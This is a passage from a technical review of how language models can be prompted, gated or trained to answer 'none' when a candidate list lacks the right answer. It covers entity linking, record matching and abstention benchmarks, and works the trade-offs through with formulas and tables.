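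The words "if you are unsure" barely changed the same model's behavior in the mathematics test. The comparison is imperfect because all the mathematics prompts already allowed abstention, while the 97% comes from a prompt that did not mention it. But one would expect this contrast if the instruction works mainly on questions that are hard for the model, whether or not a list contains the answer.

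Zong and colleagues did better with a prompt that asked for a confidence figure, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and gave points for abstaining. Rewarding abstention with *g* points raises the threshold to

p > (c + g) / (r + c)

Their main version used a reward of 1, a penalty of 1 and 0.4 points for abstaining, which gives a threshold of 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of its right answers, but it caught fewer of its errors (64%, down from 88%). Across their experiments, the points for abstaining had the strongest effect. Moon suggests that whether there is a reward matters more than its size, which would reconcile this effect with the finding that models ignore the threshold.

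An extra option can also cause models to abstain even when the prompt doesn't tell them to be careful. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to questions that all had a definite answer. The current version of the study, updated with newer models, uses 1,000 true/false logic puzzles from two collections, FLD and FOLIO, and 2,000 multiple-choice questions from four others. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose "Unknown".

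| Model | FLD, true/false | FOLIO, true/false | Multiple choice, range over four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4 | 19.4 | 0.2–3.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.4 | 22.2 | 1.0–5.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.6 | 15.4 | 0.2–7.4 |

On the true/false puzzles, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When Ling and colleagues removed the option and repeated the puzzles on which models had abstained, about 66% of the answers were right. They conclude that the models could answer these puzzles but declined to. However, guessing alone would get half of them right. If a model solves a share *k* and guesses the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, which makes *k* about a third. The models may have been unable to solve the other two thirds.

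The name of the option hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the presence of an extra option is enough to trigger abstention. It also suggests that when a prompt doesn't define the extra option, models assign it a meaning, in this case uncertainty.

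The low rates on multiple-choice questions are more relevant to candidate lists, but they don't show that a "none" option is always safe. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly rejected 18% of lists in the test on long passages described earlier. The number of options also may not explain the difference between the two formats in this study, since the questions differ in kind. In FLD and FOLIO, "Unknown" is an official answer to other puzzles, where the given facts leave the conclusion open.

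Models may also reject a list because no option has the exact wording they would use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models to recommend actions in international crises. In one check, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the model write its own recommendation. Models chose this option in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on other topics. Most of the recommendations they wrote matched a listed option, often with conditions attached or combined with another option. These scenarios have no official right answer, so the responses aren't false abstentions in the strict sense, but a model could reject a Wikidata entry in the same way because the entry's description is incomplete.

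### The position and form of "none"

Ling and colleagues placed "Unknown" first, second or third among the three options of the true/false puzzles. The abstention rate changed by at most 4.1 points. They did not test longer lists, so position might still matter in a list of 20 or 50 candidates.

Language models have had trouble with "none of the above" as an option since at least 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", whether or not the replaced option was right. Accuracy fell sharply. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, even with 20 solved examples in the prompt. Its probabilities matched its accuracy well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but those it gave to "none of the above" were much less reliable.

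These were base models, so the tendency to avoid "none" doesn't require instruction tuning or preference training, even if such training can make it worse. The same model gave fairly reliable probabilities when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false.

Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) rewrote every relation extraction label as a full sentence containing the two names (*Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*). For Marie Pospischil and Prague, the options would include "Marie Pospischil was born in the city Prague" and, in place of the label "no relation", "Marie Pospischil has no known relations to Prague". The model then chose an option by its letter. This puts "none" in the same form as the other options, so the model can compare it with the text in the same way.

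On TACRED, a standard dataset, the change raised the F1 of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 at telling related pairs from unrelated ones, from 72.8 to 78.4. The whole gain can't be attributed to the "none" sentence, because the other labels and the reply format changed too.

The new format did not always produce more abstentions. For text-davinci-003, the ratio of asserted relations to actual ones (recall divided by precision) fell from 1.86 to 1.65, so the model still asserted far too many. For Google's FLAN-T5 XXL, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 2.04. The model found many more of the true relations but also asserted relations between many more unrelated pairs. A developer who adopts a full-sentence "none" should therefore check its effect on each model.

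### A sample prompt

The following combined prompt for entity linking applies these findings. No study has tested it as a whole.

> 1. Decide whether any entry in the list is the person marked in the text.
> 2. The list comes from an automatic search and may not contain the right entry.
> 3. First write down the details the text gives about the person, such as profession, place and period. Then compare them with the entries.
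> 4. If an entry is this person, answer with its identifier, even if the spelling differs or the description is incomplete.
> 5. If no entry is this person, answer NONE. Do not choose the closest entry.
> 6. End with one line containing either "Answer: " and the identifier, or "Answer: NONE".

Each line has a reason:

- **Line 1** avoids an instruction such as "select the most appropriate entity", which implies that one of the entries is right.
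- **Line 2** says that the answer may be missing and gives a plausible cause. Otherwise the model may assume, as GPT-5-mini did with the answer 6, that whoever wrote the list intended one of the entries.
- **Line 3** asks for reasoning because some models make far more forced choices without it. When Kim and Jung told models not to explain their answers, the rate on reliably solved questions was 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 27.6% when it reasoned first. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before replying anyway, barely changed. Describing the person before comparing entries also gives the model something to check them against, much like the result of a calculation.
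- **Line 4** guards against false abstentions caused by old spellings or short Wikidata descriptions.
- **Line 5** states the condition for abstaining in terms of the list, since "if you are unsure" did little for forced choices in the mathematics test and caused many needless abstentions on factual questions. Its second sentence is aimed at errors like the choice of 1.618.
- **Line 6** gives both outcomes the same format, unlike the selection prompt that Santini and colleagues used.

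The prompt leaves out points and penalties because changing their size had little effect. It also has no reply for uncertainty, so a model that can't distinguish between two Naumanns will probably guess. If a person will review difficult cases, the developer could add the reply UNSURE for names that fit several entries. Keeping it separate from NONE would distinguish cases that need a human decision from those that need another search. However, the results with "Unknown" suggest that some models would overuse it.

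## Separating the decision to abstain from the choice

A developer can give the decision to abstain its own call to the model instead of rewording one prompt. Trained entity-linking systems separated the two decisions in a similar way long before prompting became common. *Neural Entity Linking* (2020), a survey of such systems, lists four common ways to label a name NIL. A system can do so when the search returns nothing, the best candidate's score is below a threshold, an extra "NIL" candidate ranks first, or a separate classifier rejects the top-ranked candidate. A combined prompt resembles the extra-candidate method. The separate classifier runs after the ranking, whereas the gate that Santini and colleagues used runs before the choice.

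Prompts allow four main arrangements. The table gives the number of calls for a list of *n* candidates.

| Arrangement | Procedure | Calls | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, then select | Ask whether any candidate matches. If yes, ask which one. | 1 or 2 | Too many false abstentions when few answers are missing |
| Filter, then select | Ask a yes/no question about each candidate. Then ask for a choice among those that passed. | *n* or *n* + 1 | The filter drops the right candidate or passes several wrong ones |
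| Select, then verify | Ask for the best candidate. Then ask whether that one is right, and abstain if not. | 2 | The model approves its own wrong pick |
| Ask twice | Ask without an option to abstain, then again with one. Abstain if the answers differ. | 2 | A wrong answer that stays the same gets through |

Santini and colleagues attribute the chain's lower scores on the classical commentaries to the gate, which they call "prone to generating excessive false positives" when few names are NIL. But the poor NIL scores they cite for these texts (F1 of 0.129 to 0.167) come from the version without a gate.

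### Filtering candidates one by one

*Match, Compare, or Select* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to match records across eight pairs of databases covering products, software, research papers, films and television. It used 400 records from each pair, 300 of which had a match in the other database, and a search supplied ten candidates for each record.

GPT-4o mini had an average F1 of 67.8 when it was asked a separate yes/no question about each candidate. It scored 82.3, at about a third of the cost, when a single prompt asked it to select a candidate or answer "[0]" if none matched. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores were 64.0 and 81.6. The yes/no version had no selection step, so if the model accepted three candidates for one record, at least two counted as errors. Adding six solved examples to each yes/no prompt raised GPT-4o mini's score to 77.9, still below its score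 with the selection prompt.

Yes/no questions worked better when they were used to narrow the list before a choice. In a system called ComEM, the small model Flan-T5-XL judged each candidate separately, and the four it rated highest went into the selection prompt. This raised the average to 86.4 for GPT-4o mini and 85.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at roughly half the cost of selecting from all ten candidates. The gain came partly from the shorter list, because the models' selection accuracy varied with the position of the right record, and position matters less when there are fewer candidates. ComEM's filter always passes four candidates, so the system can abstain only at the selection step.

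A filter that can reject any number of candidates is riskier. *OneNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one for entity linking. On ACE2004, a standard English dataset, it cut the average list from 42 candidates to 4. The search had found the right entry for 97.7% of names, but only 76.5% still had it after filtering. On five other datasets, the right entry remained for 80.2% to 88.5% of names. Whenever the filter drops the right entry, the selection prompt gets a list with no right answer. Liu and colleagues do not evaluate NIL answers, so we can't tell from their scores how often the later prompts abstained in these cases.

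Yamamoto and Takeda, in *Using LLM to Improve Knowledge Graph Entity Matching* (2025), used Gemma 3 27B to match entries between two fan encyclopedias about Marvel characters. Their filter rejected 57 of 1,177 right pairs (4.8%) and accepted 393 of 2,247 wrong ones (17.5%). If it accepted each of ten wrong candidates independently at that rate, it would reject all ten only 15% of the time. So even when a filter is quite accurate on single pairs, most abstentions may still have to come from the selection prompt.

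Yamamoto and Takeda then ran a selection prompt on the 387 entries that the filter had left without a match, to recover right pairs it had wrongly rejected. The prompt asked for the single best match among ten candidates. Only 93 of the entries had the right answer on the list, and the model picked it for 46 of them. In the other 294, where the right answer was missing, they report that the model often chose a candidate anyway. Without a score threshold, the extra step raised recall from 0.68 to 0.70 but lowered precision from 0.74 to 0.61. A prompt that assumes a match is poorly suited to the entries a filter rejects, because missing-answer cases are concentrated among them.

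### Verifying the pick

Wang and colleagues also tested a select-then-verify method, in which the model compared candidates in pairs to find the best one and then answered a yes/no question about it. GPT-4o mini had an average F1 of 84.4, about two points higher than with the selection prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 66.9, almost 15 points lower than with the selection prompt. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-7B did better on average with this method.

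The study doesn't report how often the models abstained, but the scores set some limits. F1 is twice the number of right picks divided by the number of picks plus the number of true matches. A model that found all 300 matches but never abstained would make 400 picks, so its score would be

2 × 300 / (400 + 300) = 85.7%

On the DBLP-ACM dataset of research papers, GPT-4o mini scored 83.3 with the selection prompt. A model that never abstained and picked 97% of the matches correctly would get the same score. Nine of the ten models scored below 85.7 on this dataset, so they may have almost never chosen the "[0]" option.

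With the comparison and yes/no check, GPT-4o mini scored 93.0 on the same records. That score allows at most 44 wrong picks, so the model must have abstained on more than half of the 100 records without a match. With ComEM's four-candidate lists it scored 90.6, which allows at most 62 wrong picks. On this dataset, checking the pick and shortening the list each prevented many forced choices that the model may have made with a selection prompt.

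Verification can also handle long lists of labels. *M-BRe* (Li, Dai and Li, 2025) applies it to relation extraction on TACRED, which has 42 labels including "no relation". The method divides the labels into seven groups, placing similar labels in different groups. A selection prompt picks one label from each group, and a yes/no prompt then checks each of the seven selected labels. If every check returns "no", the system records "no relation".

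This takes 14 calls instead of the 42 needed to check every label. The prompts used an average of 4,655 tokens (word fragments) per item, compared with 14,070 for checking every label and 1,920 for a single selection prompt. Li and colleagues report that M-BRe is about as accurate as checking every label and more than twice as fast.

The scoring behind that accuracy figure is lenient, because M-BRe can return several labels and an answer counts as correct if the right one is among them. When Li and colleagues increased the number of groups from 2 to 13, Qwen2.5-14B's F1 rose from 57.8 to 70.1, but a stricter score that penalises extra labels fell from 51.4 to 30.2.

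Each additional winner gives the check another chance to approve a wrong answer. A candidate list with one winner avoids this problem, although the check still depends on the model rejecting its own answer when it is wrong. At most five of the test's 207 items were "no relation", so the test provides almost no evidence on abstention.

### Asking twice

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, tested the fourth arrangement against a single prompt and against self-verification. In their method, the model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, then answers it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. They keep the answer if it is the same both times and count any change as an abstention, even a change from one listed option to another.

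The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, which answered without writing out any reasoning. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four collections: CommonsenseQA, QASC, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The questions range from everyday knowledge to graduate-level science. The models gave 956 correct answers out of 1,600 when they could not abstain.

| Method | Answers withheld | Right | Wrong | Share withheld that were wrong |
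|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with "I don't know" | 32 | 11 | 21 | 66% |
| Self-verification | 215 | about 92 | about 123 | 57% |
| Second Guess | 471 | 149 | 322 | 68% |

The self-verification counts are net estimates from the reported precision and error rates, because a few first answers seem to have differed between runs. If answers were withheld at random, about 40% of them would be wrong, which is the models' original error rate. Second Guess withheld the most answers, and its share of wrong answers among those withheld was still the highest.

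The study compares the methods by composite risk, the share of questions that end in either a wrong answer or the loss of a right one. It reports that this risk fell from 40.3% to 29.4% with Second Guess, 32.6% with self-verification and 38.0% with the single prompt. But for the last two methods, the reported risk equals the error rate in every test, so it leaves out the right answers they lost. Adding those back gives about 38.3% for self-verification and 38.7% for the single prompt. Second Guess reduced composite risk by 10.8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for either alternative.

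Self-verification failed in opposite ways on different models. Mistral approved all but one of its 400 answers, while Llama rejected 129, about half of which were right. After extra training on the question collections, self-verification achieved a reduction of 7.9 points, compared with 8.0 for Second Guess, but nearly all of its gain came from Qwen on SuperGPQA, where the check removed all 58 errors. The study doesn't report how many of Qwen's 42 right answers the check also removed.

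The models rarely chose the new "I don't know" option. Of the 471 answers that changed, 439 went to another listed option and 32 to "I don't know". Adding the option may therefore work mainly as a change to the prompt that exposes unstable answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't test whether asking the original question again with its options reordered would work as well.

The benefit also shrinks as accuracy rises. A line fitted to the study's results gives the reduction in composite risk as 38.97 − 0.47 × accuracy, both in percent. The line reaches zero at an accuracy of about 83%, and current models score well above that on many tests.

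Every question in this study had its right answer on the list, so the method detected uncertainty rather than missing answers. A language model that picks the nearest candidate both times would pass the comparison. If the search for Marie Pospischil returned only the animator and the model, a language model might choose the animator twice. For candidate lists, the second prompt should offer "none of these" instead of "I don't know", but no result here shows how well that would work.

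Adding an option can also make a model abandon a right answer, as "Unknown" did in the true/false puzzles that Ling and colleagues used. In 40.6% of these abstentions, an automated check found that the written reasoning supported the correct answer. Asking the models why they abstained helped little, because their explanations attributed 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions to a fault in the question, although every puzzle had a definite answer. A system could instead compare the final answer with the reasoning before it.

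### Joint and separate decisions at equal rates

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares joint and separate decisions on factual questions without listed options. In the joint version, the model learns during training both to answer and to abstain. In the separate version, the model always answers, and a confidence measure then determines whether the answer is withheld.

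To compare them fairly, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the separate check until both versions answered the same share of questions, *c*. Let *r₀* be the original model's error rate on all questions. The error rate among the questions it still answers is then

r = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

*A* is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *D* is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have answered wrongly. If two methods abstain equally often, one can therefore have a lower error rate only by giving better answers or by choosing better which questions to withhold.

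The joint method was TruthRL, which trains a model by giving it one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for an error. Its *D*, averaged over three models and three collections of questions, was 84.3%. A separate check based on the model's raw word probabilities scored 59.5%, while a check that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed scored 84.6%. With this stronger check, the separate decision was as good as the joint one, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

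Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a separate check afterwards. At equal rates of abstention, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and the separate version did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This supports separating the two tasks in training, but it is not evidence that separation alone improves the decision to abstain, because the improvement depended on the quality of the check.

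For a gate added to an unchanged selection prompt, *A* is zero, so any advantage at equal abstention rates must come from a higher *D*.

### When a gate pays

In practice, a developer may not be able to match the abstention rates and simply has to decide whether to add a gate to an existing selection prompt. The answer depends on the missing-answer rate, π. Let the selection prompt abstain with probability *a₁* when the answer is missing and *a₀* when it is listed. When the answer is listed and the model picks a candidate, the pick is right with probability *s*. Without a gate, the share of correct outcomes is

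πa₁ + (1 − π)(1 − a₀)s

Now add a gate that rejects a list with probability *g₁* when the answer is missing and *g₀* when it is listed. Assume for the moment that its decisions are independent of the selection prompt's. The share of correct outcomes becomes

π[g₁ + (1 − g₁)a₁] + (1 − π)(1 − g₀)(1 − a₀)s

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the effect of the gate:

π(1 − a₁)g₁ − (1 − π)(1 − a₀)s·g₀

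The first term counts forced choices that the gate prevents. The second counts right picks that it destroys. The gate breaks even when the terms are equal. With G = (1 − a₁)g₁ and L = (1 − a₀)s·g₀, this happens at

π = L / (G + L)

In an invented example, the selection prompt abstains on 40% of missing-answer lists and 3% of lists that contain the answer. When the answer is listed, 85% of its picks are right. The gate rejects 60% of missing-answer lists and 12% of the others. Then G = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and L = 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.099, so the break-even point is 0.099/0.459, or about 22%.

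| Missing-answer rate | Correct without gate | Correct with gate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 81.4% | 72.6% | −8.8 |
| 10% | 78.2% | 72.9% | −5.3 |
| 30% | 69.7% | 73.6% | +3.9 |
| 43.4% | 64.0% | 74.1% | +10.0 |

The lowest rate is the NIL share of the commentaries in the historical experiment, and the highest is that of the NewsEye newspapers. In that experiment, too, the gate hurt results on the commentaries and helped on the newspapers. The actual differences were mostly smaller than these.

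A more careful gate lowers the break-even point. If *g₀* fell from 12% to 4% and nothing else changed, the gate would help once the missing-answer rate reached about 8%. A better selection prompt raises the break-even point because it leaves fewer forced choices for the gate to prevent. If rewording raised *a₁* from 40% to 70% without changing *a₀*, the gate would help only above a missing-answer rate of about 35%. It therefore makes sense to improve the wording before deciding whether to add a gate.

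Among the lists that reach the selection prompt, the gate also lowers the share that lack the answer, from 30% to 16% in this example. Abstentions by the selection prompt are then right 72% of the time, down from 85% without the gate. They are still worth allowing, because per 100 original lists they prevent about five forced choices after the gate and lose fewer than two right picks. The system makes an average of 1.74 calls per list, because it skips the selection prompt for the 26% of lists that the gate rejects.

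The same calculation works for a check that verifies a pick. Here *g₁* is the share of forced choices the check rejects, and *g₀* is the share of right picks it rejects. Measuring both rates on picks the model has actually made avoids assuming independence.

### Overlapping errors

If a gate and a selection prompt use the same model on the same list, their errors are probably not independent. Two kinds of overlap between these errors matter, and they have opposite effects.

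The gate may mostly reject missing-answer lists that the selection prompt would have rejected anyway. In the example, the gate rejects 60 of every 100 missing-answer lists and the selection prompt rejects 40. If these rejections are independent, the gate prevents 36 forced choices. If all 40 of the selection prompt's rejections are among the gate's 60, the gate prevents only 20.

When the answer is listed, the gate may wrongly reject mostly hard lists, on which the selection prompt would have picked a wrong candidate or abstained. Those rejections cost nothing in accuracy. To include both effects, let *b* be the probability that the selection prompt would abstain on a missing-answer list that the gate rejects. Let *q* be the probability that it would pick correctly on a list that has the answer but that the gate rejects. The effect of the gate is then

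πg₁(1 − b) − (1 − π)g₀q

Under independence, *b* is 40% and *q* is 82%. The table shows how the break-even point changes if *b* rises to 67%, its value under complete overlap, or if *q* falls to 40%.

| | *q* = 82% | *q* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 40% | 22% | 12% |
| *b* = 67% | 33% | 19% |

There is good evidence that *q* is lower than independence implies. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B answered questions from retrieved documents and could abstain. It was right on 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer. When forced to answer the rest, it was right on only 10.9%. We can't use that figure as *q*, because the documents may have lacked the answers to some of those questions. Second Guess offers a cleaner comparison because the correct answer was always listed, and 32% of the withheld answers were right,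 compared with 60% of all answers.

None of these studies measures *b* for a gate. A different model for the gate might reduce the overlap, but it could also be worse at recognising a match.

### Unequal costs

A wrong link and a false abstention lower accuracy by the same amount. In a historical database, though, a wrong link may attach an actress's reviews to an animator's biography, and readers may never notice the mistake. A false abstention may only send the name to an archivist for checking.

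Suppose that a false abstention costs 1 and a wrong link costs *w*. Preventing a forced choice then saves *w*. When the answer is listed, replacing a wrong pick with an abstention saves *w* − 1, a benefit that accuracy ignores. With independent errors, the saving from the gate is

π(1 − a₁)g₁w − (1 − π)(1 − a₀)g₀[s − (1 − s)(w − 1)]

If a wrong link is three times as harmful as a false abstention, the break-even point in the example falls from 22% to about 6%. If it is only a third as harmful, the point rises to 48%. The second case could apply when an editor checks every proposed link but never looks at names marked NIL.

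The bracket reaches zero when *w* = 1/(1 − s), which is 6.7 in the example. Above that value, the gate is worth using even if the search always finds the right answer, because the wrong picks it prevents outweigh the right picks it loses. This calculation leaves out the cost of the extra calls and of any human checking.

### Measuring the effect on a sample

A developer can estimate the effect without knowing any of these probabilities by running both prompts on every list in a labelled sample, including the lists that the gate rejects. Among the rejected lists, let *F* be the number of forced choices the selection prompt makes, and *R* the number of right picks. If a forced choice is as bad as a lost right pick, the gate helps when *F* is larger than *R*, whatever the overlap between the two prompts.

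The sample has to be fairly large. In the invented example with 30% of answers missing, 1,000 names would give about 108 prevented forced choices and 69 lost right picks, a difference of 39 with a standard error of about 13 (roughly the square root of *F* + *R*). With 100 names, the expected difference and its standard error are both about 4, so a useful gate could easily look harmful.

If the share of lists with missing answers differs between the sample and the collection in which the system will run, the developer should divide *F* by the number of missing-answer lists in the sample and *R* by the number of other lists. Multiplying each rate by the expected share of that type of list in the new collection gives the gain and loss there. This correction matters particularly for removal tests, because the tester decides how many answers to delete.

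## Training a selector and setting a score threshold

Better prompts don't change the model. A developer who has names with known answers can also use them to train the model that selects a candidate, or to set a score threshold that determines when a match is doubtful enough for the system to abstain.

### Examples whose right answer is "none"

A model trained only on lists that contain the right answer learns to rank candidates but not to reject them all. Zhou and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with GenDecider. They ran a keyword search for each of 49,275 names from online encyclopedias and kept the top ten candidates. The right entry was missing from 18,661 of these lists (38%), and for those lists the target output was "None". They then trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on all the lists.

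On four encyclopedias that were not in the training data, the untrained model had an average F1 of 25.8. GenDecider reached 76.9, and a version without the "None" option reached 70.1.

The published precision and recall imply that the option prevented about 150 wrong picks among 1,200 names in the Forgotten Realms encyclopedia and lost about 50 right ones. In Yu-Gi-Oh!, where the search missed far more entries, it prevented about 940 wrong picks among 3,374 names and lost about 60 right ones. For names identical to the title of their entry, the option lowered F1 from 91.1 to 90.7.

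### Setting NIL against every candidate

GenDecider is trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the right output. Preference training also shows the model wrong outputs and teaches it to favour the right one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses one wrong output per example, but Nguyen and colleagues use every wrong candidate on the list. If a name is labelled NIL and the search returned an animator and a fashion model, their training compares NIL with each.

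Let *r(e)* be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of output *e*, averaged over its tokens. For a list with right output *e⁺* and wrong candidates *e₁* to *eₙ*, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(β[r(e⁺) − r(eᵢ)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and β is a positive constant that sets the strength of the preference. Before training, every difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. A comparison contributes 0.13 to the loss if β times the difference is 2, and 2.13 if it is −2. Training therefore changes the model most in response to candidates that have gained probability relative to the right output. Each comparison is separate, so the candidates don't share a fixed total of probability as they did in the older question-answering systems.

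The table gives F1 scores on the newspaper collections from the historical experiment. The last column gives scores for the best version of Santini and colleagues' system, which is the two-step chain for every collection except HIPE-2020 French.

| Test set | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, one wrong candidate | DPO, all wrong candidates | Santini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
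| HIPE-2020 French | 65.7 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| HIPE-2020 German | 59.6 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| HIPE-2020 English | 65.2 | 46.2 | 70.9 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| NewsEye French | 57.9 | 44.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 | 66.2 |
| NewsEye German | 49.2 | 36.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 55.6 |
| NewsEye Swedish | 53.3 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 52.1 |
| NewsEye Finnish | 60.4 | 38.4 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 50.9 |

The trained selector beats the earlier system, which uses a combined prompt. But the two systems also used different searches and models, and only one was trained on labelled names, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task. With the prompt alone, the newer system scored lower than the earlier one on five of the seven sets. A fair test would run the trained selector with and without a gate.

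Supervised fine-tuning did worse than prompting on every set. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B instead of their main model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which did not train stably this way. The change of model probably doesn't explain the result, since Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning scored 67.0, 61.0 and 61.1 on the three HIPE-2020 sets, well above its fine-tuned scores.

Preference training is not reliable on every model either. With all wrong candidates, it raised Qwen3-14B's score on NewsEye German from 50.0 to 62.6 but lowered its score on HIPE-2020 German from 61.0 to 51.8.

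Most of gpt-oss-20b's improvement came from names with no entry. Nguyen and colleagues roughly grouped the names by type of difficulty. In the group for NIL and gaps in the knowledge base, which has 3,636 names, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 62.1%. This accounts for about 500 of the roughly 700 correct answers gained across all groups. The trained model still got 38% of this group wrong.

### Gaps in the training lists

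In the four test sets for which Nguyen and colleagues plot this result, the search returned no candidates for only 17.0% to 40.7% of the NIL names. For the rest, it returned plausible entries that the selector had to reject. Empty lists were easier, and in a small check the selector answered NIL for all 50. When the list contained only the right entry, the selector chose it in 44 of 50 cases.

The training data also omit cases where a name had an entry but the search missed it, because Nguyen and colleagues added the missing entry to the list before training. The model was therefore never trained to answer "none" after a failed search. NIL examples look the same in a prompt and should partly make up for this, but the training data still contain too few missing answers.

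On HIPE-2020 French, for example, 20.2% of names are NIL, and the search misses the right entry for 12.8% of the others. About 30% of the lists therefore lack the right answer, and a third of these come from failed searches. GenDecider's training kept the lists from failed searches and used "None" as the target, which suits a system that should search again after an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues omitted these lists, which did not lower their F1 because F1 gives no credit for abstaining after a failed search.

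Another gap in the training could encourage false abstentions. When the right entry is on the list, the training compares it with the other candidates, but compares it with NIL only if the search returned NIL. The training therefore includes many comparisons where NIL is the right answer but few where it is the wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues report that wrong NIL answers remain a problem. Adding NIL as a wrong option whenever the right entry is listed might reduce them, though nobody has tested this.

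### How much "none" to include

The share of "none" examples in the training data can greatly affect how often a model abstains. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models to answer questions about dates from a document, or to reply "No Answer". One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, but she had divorced in 1965, so the correct reply is "No Answer". The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, and always abstained when the share was 50%.

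They also compared training methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reduced both correct and incorrect abstentions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, led to more correct abstentions than supervised fine-tuning did when questions were easy, but fewer when they were hard.

The rewards may explain part of this. A right answer earned up to 2 points, a right abstention earned 1, and any other outcome earned nothing apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. To maximise its reward, the model should abstain only when the question is more than twice as likely to be unanswerable as the model's answer is to be right. Near misses also earned partial credit for shared words, which further encourages guessing.

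The training did not carry over to other tasks. Before training, the model abstained correctly on 18 of 240 unanswerable multiple-choice questions from MMLU and wrongly on 103 others. After reinforcement learning on the easy date questions, it abstained correctly on 8 and wrongly on 1. On reading-comprehension questions, correct abstentions fell from 1,266 to 11 out of 1,531. A developer who trains a selector on one kind of list should test it again before using it on another.

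Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed only ten small training updates on a single question to change how often a model abstains. The question was about the price of a 36-minute payphone call, but it left out the initial rate. They instructed a fixed copy of the model to abstain from unanswerable questions, then trained the model, without that instruction, to match the copy's word probabilities.

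On Qwen3-4B, training raised correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% for the instruction alone. Accuracy on answerable questions fell to 87.1%, compared with 90.3% for the instruction. Training therefore has higher overall accuracy than the instruction only if more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable.

The result also depends on the model and the example. On Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction worked better than the training. Two other unanswerable questions, both intricate puzzles, produced almost no gain on Qwen3-4B. Li and Gu tested questions with missing information rather than candidate lists, so it is unclear whether training a selector on one list without a right answer would help as much.

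### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

A model may detect fairly well that the right answer is missing and still seldom abstain. Li (2026), in *Seeing the Options*, trained a model to choose which part of a web page to click. The model receives a task and up to 16 small images cut from a screenshot, and assigns a probability to each image and to "none". The right element was missing from the images in 4% to 6% of cases.

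Li used AUROC to measure how well the probability of "none" separates cases whose answer is missing from cases whose answer is listed. AUROC is the chance that a random missing-answer case gets a higher "none" probability than a random listed-answer case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on three test sets, but it abstained on only 34% to 43% of the missing-answer cases because the cut-off was too strict.

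A cut-off that suits one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Li tested several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Across checkpoints from one training run, the model abstained on between 27% and 94% of cases where the right image was missing, while its accuracy when the right image was listed stayed between 91% and 93%.

The way the model computes "none" accounts for this. If *s* is the score of the best candidate, then

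P(none) = σ((b − s)/τ)

The values of *b* and *τ* hardly changed during training. The choice between candidates depends only on the differences between their scores, so if training raises every score by the same amount, the model picks the same image as before, but the probability of "none" falls. With *τ* at about 0.14, raising every score by 0.1 lowers that probability from 50% to 33%. Differences in the general level of the scores explained about 90% of the variation in abstention between checkpoints.

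Li's remedy is to set in advance the share of cases on which the model abstains. The system collects "none" scores on a sample of requests, which need no labels, and abstains whenever a new score would fall in the top 9.4% of that sample. Across 25 checkpoints, this reduced the standard deviation of the abstention rate on missing-answer cases from 16.5 to 4.9 percentage points.

The right share depends on the missing-answer rate π. If the model should catch a fraction *r* of the missing answers and wrongly reject a fraction *f* of the other lists, it has to abstain on

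πr + (1 − π)f

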